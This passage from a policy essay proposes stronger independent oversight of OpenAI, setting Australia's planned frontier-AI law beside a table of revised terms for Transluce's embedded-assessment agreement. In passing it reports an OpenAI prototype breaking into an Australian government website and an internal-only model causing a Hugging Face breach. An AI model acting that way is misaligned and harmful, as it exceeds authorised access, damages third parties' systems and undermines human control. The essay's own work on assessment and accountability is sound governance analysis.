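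Governments may act before developers do. On November 10, 2026, Australia announced that it would pass a law requiring frontier developers to manage serious risks, allow independent evaluations and report incidents rapidly, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). A new regulator would enforce the law with "significant penalties". An OpenAI prototype had broken into an Australian government website in June. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the government only in September, in a message to a general inbox that staff check once a day. A legal deadline for reporting would have exposed OpenAI to penalties for that delay.

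The government has not published a bill or a starting date, and a developer might leave a fairly small market rather than comply. Regulators can also lack expertise and lose interest when nothing goes wrong. But a developer that wants its oversight to last could sign an agreement with a public authority now, as OpenAI did with California's attorney general. The agreement could include a penalty for weakening the developer's safety committee.

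### Rewriting one assessor's agreement

OpenAI's agreement with Transluce, a nonprofit research group, is a good one to rewrite because Transluce has described its terms clearly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* calls the project a first step and says the access is not "employee-like". The table lists the terms next to possible replacements.

| Term | Agreement of November 2026 | Possible replacement | Past failure it addresses |
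|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests after the main stage of training | Also training, internal use, and whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules | BP's reforms barely reached the Macondo well |
| Access | A handful of models and selected tests and records; OpenAI decides on further requests | The same records as OpenAI's risk staff, apart from listed exceptions; requests succeed unless the safety committee refuses within five days | Carnival prepared its ships before inspections |
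| Staff contact | Researchers who can provide context | Private conversations with any employee, and protection from retaliation | The message board warning of May 2026 did not reach the leaders who needed it |
| Choice of assessors | OpenAI approves each person and can screen for security and conflicts of interest | OpenAI must give reasons for a refusal, and the committee hears appeals | TEPCO's board chose its own reviewers |
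| Funding | No payment; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace | Costs paid in advance into a fund outside managers' control | Contractors at Brumadinho may have tried to please managers |
| Urgent dangers | Disputes go to a contact, then to executives and the committee; Transluce can also approach the committee directly | Assessors alert the committee at once, and the activity stops until it votes | Staff let OpenAI's security test continue on June 27 |
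| Publication | OpenAI can request redactions; nothing about internal-only models | Findings on all models, after a delay if needed; the number of serious problems always public | An internal-only model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach |
| Length | Six weeks | At least a year, and until OpenAI passes an agreed test | PG&E's probation ended with its trees still uncleared |

Some of the existing terms should stay. Transluce gives the safety committee a complete, unredacted report, so managers can't decide what the directors read. It also controls the text of its public report and will say which requests for access OpenAI refused.

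Transluce would need different staff, or a partner, to carry out the rewritten agreement, because a group that is good at judging tests may not be good at interviewing frightened employees or checking whether managers keep promises. OpenAI could fairly object to an outside group stopping its work. The agreement can limit the disruption by restricting the stop to the activity in question and requiring the committee to vote within two days. If the committee met that deadline, ten false alarms a year would interrupt work on the affected projects for at most 20 days in total. If it missed the deadline, the activity would remain stopped, which gives OpenAI's managers a strong reason to make sure that the directors meet.

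If OpenAI accepted only a few changes, the most useful would probably be to let assessors talk privately with staff and publish findings on internal models. Neither change requires OpenAI to slow down. If both had been in place in May 2026, an assessor might have heard about the message board weeks before the attack, though someone at OpenAI would still have had to stop the test. The two organisations have not settled the details of their next assessment, so they could try these terms then.
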